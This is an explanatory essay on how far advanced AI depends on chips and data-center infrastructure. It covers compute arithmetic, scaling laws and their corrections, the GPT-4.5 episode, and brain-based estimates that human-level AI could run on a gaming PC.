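# Whether advanced AI depends on specific hardware and physical infrastructure

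## What it means for AI to depend on hardware

The leading artificial intelligence systems of 2026 run on many thousands of specialised chips working together, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Some people see this dependence on hardware as a lasting fact about machine intelligence, while others see it as a feature of present methods that a better algorithm could remove. Which view is right affects how fast AI can improve and who can build it.

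### How a model works

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, which consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a row of several thousand numbers. The row then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, the program multiplies the row by large tables of weights (matrices) to produce a new row, where each number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. A last table turns the final row into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the program picks a high-scoring token as the next piece of text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which add an operation called attention that lets each token's row draw on the rows of earlier tokens in proportion to their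 relevance.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model. After each batch, the program compares the model's scores for possible next tokens with the tokens that actually came next. It works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm.

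Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and using the model is called inference. The model produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs through all its layers again to produce the next. So-called reasoning systems write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so each answer takes more computation.

### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is the amount of calculation, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Training compute is the total used to produce a model, and inference compute is the amount needed for each use of the finished model.

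Both follow from the size of the tables. In a forward pass through the layers each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts it. That makes 2 FLOP per weight. Training also needs the backward pass, and the textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives its cost: for every table, two further multiplications of the same size, one to find how the error changes with the weights and one to pass the error down to the layer below. Hence two rules of thumb:

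- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The factor of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8. The software described in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) can raise the factor from 6 to 8 because it saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, which adds one more forward pass. The rules also leave out the arithmetic for attention between tokens, which also consists of multiplying tables and grows with the square of the text's length. For the models in the GPT-3 paper, this was usually under a tenth of the total. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, in a model with typical proportions it exceeds the rest only once the text is longer than eight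 times the width of a row, or about 64,000 tokens for a model 8,000 numbers wide.

One reason designers settled on matrix multiplication is that chips can do it efficiently. To multiply two square tables of side N, a chip moves on the order of N² numbers but does on the order of N³ operations. Doubling the side increases the data moved fourfold and the arithmetic eightfold, so large tables keep a chip calculating instead of waiting for data. The weighted sums that make up the result are also independent of one another, so thousands of small circuits can work on them at the same time. Today's models therefore suit today's chips partly because designers chose operations that run well on them. A design that did its arithmetic in a different pattern might run slowly on these chips even if it needed less arithmetic.

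### What a data center supplies

The chips that do this work are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), or Google's equivalent, tensor processing units. Each chip has a theoretical top speed, measured in FLOP/s, and its utilization is the share of that speed that a real program achieves.

Memory often keeps utilization low. When a model generates one token for one user, the chip multiplies a single row of numbers by each table of weights, so it uses each weight it fetches for only two operations before it needs the next. AI chips therefore sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and operators process many users' requests together so that the chip can use each fetched weight for all of them. Training also strains memory capacity, because the chips must either store intermediate results or recalculate them. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a 64-layer model processing four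 million tokens at a time would have to store about 84 terabytes of intermediate results to avoid all recalculation.

No single chip has room for an advanced model and its data, so engineers split them across many chips, which have to exchange partial results throughout the run. Slow links leave fast chips idle, which is the main reason engineers put the chips in one building with dense networking. The building needs a steady supply of power, and it needs air or liquid cooling because almost all the electricity a chip draws ends up as heat. These parts cannot substitute for one another, so even a building full of chips cannot compute anything while it lacks its grid connection.

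### Measuring what the compute buys

The same amount of compute can produce a better or worse model, depending on the method used. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability, and algorithmic progress is the increase in that efficiency over time. Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A method that matches an older result with a quarter of the compute has a gain of four. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of algorithmic progress because it beats its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. However, GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, so some of its lead probably comes from inference compute, which the measure misses because it counts only training compute.

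Capability has no natural unit. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near the top. Epoch AI uses models with results on several benchmarks to link easy and hard ones and estimate how difficult each is. A model then gets more credit for doing well on the harder ones. An ECI value means little alone, but Epoch AI also fits a curve for each benchmark that converts the value into an expected score on that benchmark.

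The nonprofit METR uses human working time instead. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

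METR's tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026, added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One new task was to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of the models' designs useful. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence of a model's ability to do work that a machine can check, but much weaker evidence of its research judgment.

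### Four claims in one word

The sentence "AI depends on hardware" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that AI needs some physical machine, which nobody disputes.

The claim that AI needs a *large amount* of compute can be about the methods developers know, or about every method anyone could ever find. Records of past training runs are direct evidence about known methods, but much weaker evidence about undiscovered ones.

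The claim that AI needs a particular kind of hardware is separate from the claim that it needs a certain amount of computation. Two people might agree that training a capable model takes 10²⁶ FLOP and still disagree about whether gaming cards scattered through private homes could supply it. The weak version of the hardware claim is that GPUs and similar chips can do the job at an acceptable cost, while ordinary processors cannot. The strong version is that no number of conventional digital chips would be enough.

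The remaining claim is that AI needs an *industrial base* of chip factories, memory makers, power stations and builders. How pressing that need is depends on the time span and on how much hardware AI requires. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, existing data centers would go on training and running models until their parts wore out. Industry is needed for growth and replacement. If a desktop computer were enough to train a highly capable system, the world's existing computers would meet the need for a long time.

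### Finding a capability and running it

Developing an AI capability for the first time can take vastly more hardware than using it afterwards.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes enough about its models to quantify this. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token. Only these active parameters count in the rules of thumb. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens.

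| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion | about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One generated token | 2 × 49 billion | about 10¹¹ FLOP |

If a word is one or two tokens long, writing it takes between 1 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The pre-training run took as much arithmetic as writing 99 trillion tokens. A machine that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a rate within reach of a single AI chip, would do the arithmetic for one token in about a thousandth of a second and for the pre-training run in about 3,000 years. Ten thousand such machines, with no loss from coordination, would take about 112 days to do the pre-training.

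The true gap is wider, because the estimate omits attention, post-training and every experiment before the final run. Those experiments use a lot of compute; Bengio and colleagues note that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. V4-Pro is also not among the largest models, and the biggest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times its pre-training figure.

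A model that uses little compute per word can still need specialized hardware. Different tokens use different parameters, so a machine must keep all 1.6 trillion in fast memory to answer quickly. Even at half a byte each, the compact format DeepSeek uses for most of them, the parameters fill about 800 gigabytes, which requires several AI chips and their HBM. Total compute use can also be large. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week. If that many people each used 1,000 tokens a day from a model of this size, their use would match its pre-training compute in under five months.

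Still, the cost of running a given capability tends to fall after someone has reached it. Later in 2026, DeepSeek released a smaller model with at most 16 billion active parameters, no more than a third of V4-Pro's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base version performed about as well as V4-Pro's in the developer's own tests. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is another way to make a capability cheaper. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with only 1,000 examples. But distillation requires an existing teacher, so it spreads a capability and does not by itself advance the frontier. A small model that performs well is therefore poor evidence that its abilities could have been first developed on small hardware.

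DeepSeek releases V4 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the hardware needed to train it. They still need hardware that can run the model. Similarly, if a researcher found a much more efficient algorithm, existing data centers could use it at once. Existing capacity that a better algorithm could exploit in this way is called a compute overhang.

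### The four views

People who argue about AI and hardware mostly hold one of four positions, or a mixture of them:

- Capability comes mainly from more computing power, a view that leans on scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute.
- The right algorithm, once someone finds it, would run on a small computer, much as the human brain manages on very little power.
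- Physical limits on chips and energy will soon stop progress, whatever happens to the algorithms.
- Intelligence needs a particular kind of hardware, and adding more of the present kind will not produce it.

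## The view that capability comes mainly from more computing power

The belief that machine intelligence requires more powerful computers is at least fifty years old. The roboticist Hans Moravec came to it in the early 1970s, when he worked on computer vision at Stanford and found the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, far too slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that the human visual system applies some 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 would have needed 160 seconds for just one of these operations, which made it more than a million times too slow.

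Moravec compared AI researchers to early aircraft designers. A plane with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing to get off the ground, but a strong engine can lift even a crude plane, and its builders can then improve the wing by trial and error. He thought AI researchers were like designers with weak engines. Their computers weren't powerful enough to test methods that needed a lot of computation, so they spent their time looking for more efficient ones, which might not exist. He also thought algorithms mattered, but he expected people to find them faster on more powerful computers.

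His later paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) added a historical argument. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but tight budgets and a growing number of research groups left the typical AI program on a machine that ran about one million instructions a second (1 MIPS). After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs soon began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles over long distances. Moravec compared this with chess, whose prestige attracted large computers even in the decades when most AI programs ran on small ones. Chess programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. Chess suits search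 unusually well, though, so the comparison is better evidence that weak hardware held AI back than that strong hardware alone would have been enough.

The same paper estimates how much computing power a human-level machine would need. The retina seems to make a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. The estimate is rough, and his earlier figures were lower. According to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), they were 10¹² in the 1970s and 10¹³ in the 1980s.

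A single AI chip can now sustain about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, although it costs far more than a home computer. Training takes much more computing power, as Moravec also foresaw. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every machine. Even a computer of that size would need about three years to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

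John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, objected in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the day might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. This objection still applies to the compute view. He also pointed out that a slow computer can run a good program if given enough time. If brute force could solve vision, researchers should be able to demonstrate it by running a PDP-10 on one picture for 160,000 seconds, or about two days.

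Moravec allowed in *ripples and puddles* that existing hardware might plausibly be sufficient for reasoning, as some people thought, but he called the idea absurd for the senses, which take in megabytes of raw data a second. McCarthy's test is fair for a finished program, but it works less well against Moravec's point about research, because someone who waits two days for each result cannot try many ideas. McCarthy himself allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

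### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from this history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so the natural way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works for a while, but the price of computation keeps falling, and eventually a more general method that can use the extra computing power overtakes the handcrafted one.

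Sutton gives four examples. In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed features in favour of neural networks. Sutton concludes that search and learning methods seem to keep improving however much compute they get.

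Sutton's claim is about which algorithms work best. He favors search and learning, and even the vision networks he praises have some built-in structure, such as applying the same small filter all over an image. He also picked his examples from successes in hindsight, and he does not look for general methods that received plenty of compute and still failed. The essay makes a good case for choosing methods that scale, but it does not show how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

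### Scaling laws

Researchers at OpenAI measured that relationship in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They tested how well each model predicted text by calculating its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. They found that the loss fell along a power law as they increased the model's size, its data or its training compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range.

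Two years later a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that became the standard one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, write the final loss as

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
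- A/Nᵅ is the penalty for having a model of limited size.
- B/Dᵝ is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, E, α and β are constants that the researchers choose to fit their measurements.

The two penalties together are the reducible error. Training compute C is about 6ND, so for a fixed C, doubling the model's size means halving the amount of text. The best split balances the two penalties, and both then shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β).

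Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times more compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower this rate as training proceeds, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run. This made short runs look worse than necessary and extra data seem less valuable.

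To test their version, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and was trained on over four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion). It beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

### What ten times more compute buys

The constants need a correction before anyone uses them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula's printed constants fitted them badly. One reason was rounding. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected exponents change the result only a little:

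| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible error from 10 times more compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible error | 88 times | 49 times |

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times more compute, split optimally between model size and training data, would lower the loss to about 1.92. The probability the model typically (by geometric mean) assigns to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, compared with 16.2% for a perfect predictor.

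That looks like a poor return on a tenfold increase in cost, but believers in scaling reply that small gains per token can become large gains on a task. Suppose a job takes 100 consecutive steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, while one at 99.9% finishes it 90% of the time.

The formula's advice on how to split a compute budget has held up well, but its long-range forecasts of the loss are less reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the main recommendation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. They then used these alternative fits to predict results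 at 300 times the compute of the largest run. For the same target loss, the estimates of the compute required differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Imprecise fitting accounts for only some of this spread, since two nearly perfect fits in an artificial example still differed by a factor of 75.

The formula's shape may also be slightly wrong. It adds separate penalties for size and data, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate terms allow. Adding one exponent to link the terms reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their largest runs, which they had held back from the fit. An error of 5% is serious because ten times more compute would change Chinchilla's total loss by less than 3%.

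Some forecasts have nonetheless been accurate. In Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between an invented believer and an invented skeptic, the believer cites OpenAI's report that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer who keeps the training recipe fixed and fits the curve carefully can evidently predict performance at much larger scales. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ between regimes.

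### Growth, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers have acted on these curves. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If the whole increase went into pre-training, the reducible error would fall by roughly a third, even without better algorithms. The disagreement that Mlodozeniec and Frei found between equally good fits would equal 20 months to three years of growth.

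Since 2024 developers have also been using compute for reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a problem, and for inference, where a reasoning model can work longer on each answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, its charts showed scores on a mathematics competition rising steadily with both kinds of compute. For people who hold the compute view, this meant developers had two new ways to scale just as larger pre-training runs were becoming very expensive.

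The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same charts, because their horizontal axes are logarithmic. By his rule of thumb, raising the mathematics score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, used about ten times as much of this training as o1, but o1 could match it by writing about three times as many tokens. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of software repair and graduate-level science, and Ord infers that this gap may reflect another tenfold increase in training. If the pattern is general, ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance only as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

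Pre-training has always had diminishing returns too, so they alone do not set reinforcement learning apart. On the corrected Chinchilla exponents, 10,000 times more pre-training compute removes about four-fifths of the reducible error. A developer also trains a model once but runs inference at every use. Suppose raising reinforcement learning compute from one unit to ten lets the model give the same answers with a third of the tokens. The savings exceed the extra nine units once inference would otherwise have used more than about 13.5 units, which could easily happen with a popular model.

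Ord's argument about the future is stronger. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of the training budget, so the first few tenfold increases were cheap. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase is very expensive. This is a good reason to expect slower gains from reinforcement learning. But if every further step takes ten times more compute, AI will depend even more on hardware until somebody finds a better method.

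### GPT-4.5 and the case against giant machines

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the usual example of scaling gone wrong. Much of the engineer Glenn Lockwood's *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) is about it, though he calls it only a "magic" model. Lockwood helped run very large training clusters at Microsoft before he moved to the data company VAST. In his account, GPT-4's success in 2023 persuaded OpenAI and Microsoft that a much bigger supercomputer would produce a much better model. OpenAI released the resulting model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, deprecated it in April and shut it down in July.

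Lockwood gives two reasons why the model was not worth the trouble. First, training at that scale is hard. The newest chips, network parts and software all arrive together and fail in new ways, so specialists have to watch the run around the clock for weeks. A run can also go wrong late and waste all the work before it. Second, the model was expensive to serve to users. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's mainstream model at the time. Lockwood assumes that the price reflected the hardware and that GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight GPUs, which would mean one copy of GPT-4.5 occupied about 120 GPUs.

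OpenAI's first reasoning model drew far more enthusiasm than GPT-4.5. Lockwood infers that it trained on a smaller and older machine, because the two models were released close together and Microsoft had announced no second giant cluster. He also looked at a couple of dozen recent production training runs and found that developers now tend to train moderately sized models for hours or days, instead of huge ones for months. He attributes the enormous clusters still opening, such as Microsoft's 450-megawatt Fairwater design, mostly to sunk costs. Microsoft first bought land for the Wisconsin site in mid-2023, when scaling up models looked like the obvious plan.

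Much of this is convincing, especially Lockwood's first-hand account of the practical difficulties of very large runs. The evidence about the reasoning model is circumstantial, because OpenAI has said little about how it trained the model. A reasoning model also starts from a pre-trained one, so its success still depends partly on earlier spending on scale. Sunk costs can explain why a company finishes a building, but they explain new orders less well.

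Lockwood's conclusion also conflates the size of a model, the size of a single machine and the total amount of compute. He notes that a one-month run on 10,000 GPUs could take three days on 100,000, which is the same number of GPU-hours. His case is strong against enormous models and fairly strong against connecting all the chips into one machine. But it offers little evidence on whether a developer's total compute, including experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, can stop growing.

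The scaling formula supports the move to smaller models for popular products. A developer can train a small model on more text than the Chinchilla split suggests, using somewhat more computing power to reach the same loss, and then use less for every answer. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the model card for an openly released research model, recommends this approach for heavy use.

Lockwood also thinks that the scaling laws that predicted GPT-4's success failed with GPT-4.5, but the model's short life does not establish that. If OpenAI trained it with ten times GPT-4's compute (it has not published the figure), the laws would have predicted about a third less reducible error. That is consistent with a model that was better in many small ways but far too expensive to serve. Showing that the laws failed would require the model's actual loss, which OpenAI has not released. The episode does show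 that a predictable improvement can cost more than it is worth.

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 despite probably using less training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the compute view, in which only training compute counts. A broader version that also counts inference compute is consistent with this result but harder to test, because developers rarely publish all the figures it depends on.

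### What lower loss leaves open

The loss averages over all kinds of text, and a particular skill may depend on very few tokens. A model can improve its average by getting better at common phrases and still fail at long division. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists two phenomena that show lower loss does not always come with better performance: emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear in larger ones, and inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task.

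The main complaint of the skeptic in Patel's debate is that language models already beat people at predicting the next token, but nobody wants them for that. In 2023 the skeptic could add that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs. That point is now much weaker, because less than two years later GPT-5 had a time horizon of more than two hours. Still, curves of prediction loss had not shown when this improvement would happen, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably account for much of it.

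Scaling laws also don't specify which hardware does the computation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) calls the C in the formula "logical compute", an abstraction that leaves out most details of how a real system carries out the calculation. Such a law can therefore support the claim that AI needs a lot of arithmetic, but not the further claim that the arithmetic has to happen on GPUs.

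Evidence that capability rises with compute does not establish the minimum amount of compute a capability requires. Within one set of experiments, researchers vary the compute and hold the training recipe steady, so the link between compute and loss is causal. Comparisons across the industry are weaker evidence because developers with the most compute also tend to have more researchers and data, and later models use both more compute and better methods.

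Even the controlled experiments measure only how much compute their own training method needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that switching from Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's cut the compute needed for the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models on the scale of Google's PaLM. Kaplan's curve accurately described one way to train a transformer, but another way needed less compute. Any scaling law therefore puts an upper limit on the compute needed for a given loss, but doesn't show how much less a better algorithm could need.

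## The view that the right algorithm would run on a small computer

People who think advanced AI could run on a small computer usually start from the human brain, which has general intelligence and runs on about 20 watts. They argue that the brain's computation is enough for human-level thought, so a computer running the right algorithm would not need to do more computation than the brain.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimates how much compute it would take to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a system that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. Assuming researchers have already had about three years to make the method efficient, he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia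 RTX 4090 graphics card, could run such a system at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

A neuron signals other neurons by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so a spike crossing a synapse is a little like multiplying an input by a weight in an artificial network. To express the brain's activity in FLOP/s, one counts the spikes that cross synapses each second and decides how many arithmetic operations to assign to each crossing.

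Joseph Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's figures and lowers them:

| | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
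| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000 because it multiplies three uncertainties: a factor of ten in the number of synapses, ten in the firing rate and a hundred in the arithmetic. Better measurements could narrow the first two, but the third depends on what a synapse does. If it only passes on a weighted signal, one FLOP is about right. If the exact timing of spikes and the interactions between neighboring synapses also matter, copying it faithfully takes many more.

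Carlsmith also used three other methods. The functional method, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The limit method estimates the most computation the brain's energy could support, and the communication method starts from how much information neurons can send one another. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ was less than 10%.

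Byrnes thinks Carlsmith was too cautious. The high synapse count seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that treated every neuron like the richly connected pyramidal cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He also cites a model in which clusters of synapses do little more than logical ANDs and ORs, which would take much less than one FLOP per spike. Byrnes's upper value of 10¹⁴ matches Moravec's estimate from the retina.

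Byrnes calls this a very conservative upper bound, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to imitate its parts. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, yet a programmer who wanted a perfect software copy struggled to run it in real time on a 3,000-megahertz PC. Looser copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would lower the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for a similar shortcut with the brain, though he admits he offers no justification for the number. The shortcut also depends on knowing what the original machine is doing. The people who wrote the looser copies knew how the games should look and play, but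 nobody understands the cortex that well.

The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just under the bound. Since utilization is never perfect, the card is enough only if the bound overestimates the computation needed. Chess offers one reason to think it does. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, says a program can play far better than any human with a much smaller "brain" than an insect's. In Byrnes's rough check, a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

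Other forecasters expected AGI to need far more hardware. When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his upper value. He suspects some of the gap comes from their easier definition of AGI, which a huge language model might meet by brute force.

### Fitting a mind into memory

A computer also has to store what the mind knows and fetch it quickly. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses held one byte, the total would be 100 terabytes, more than 4,000 times the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

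Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less than that. He guesses that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that the model holds a hundred times more vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge than any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about one gigabyte. The areas that deal with it make up roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he notes that this equals storing 100 bits a second for 25 years, which seems to him rather high. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

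On these figures, each synapse holds only about a thousandth of a bit. Byrnes suggests this is because the brain needs many copies of the same information. An image program can apply one edge detector across a whole picture, but each small patch of visual cortex has to learn its own. Synapses also perform calculations, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

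One commenter objected that this reasoning is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already held all the information that human-level language requires. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage is their ability to work out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributes more to how they learn than to how much information they have stored. He may be right, but this is also an assumption, because nobody has found the algorithm yet.

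In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that that much English text would compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorized phone books, which compress less well, so he raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. He also admitted that he had not clearly separated the information a brain uses from the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start.

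Byrnes left his probabilities unchanged, because he had already allowed for errors of this size and thinks the extra capacity matters less than 1% of the time. Still, the correction weakens his case more than he suggests. A hundred gigabytes does not fit in the card's own memory, and even if it did, the card could read it only ten times a second. The estimate now works only if most of what the mind knows can stay in slower memory until it is needed. Byrnes has some evidence for this, since people often need a hint to remember something and so cannot be searching their whole memory all the time.

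Memory can become the limit before arithmetic does, as it does for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, an RTX 4090 at full speed could do the arithmetic for some 850 tokens a second. When the card serves a single user, it has to fetch roughly 25 gigabytes of active parameters for each token, which cuts the rate to about 40 a second. That is still faster than anyone talks. The amount of memory is a bigger obstacle than its speed in this case, because the full set of parameters would fill more than 30 such cards.

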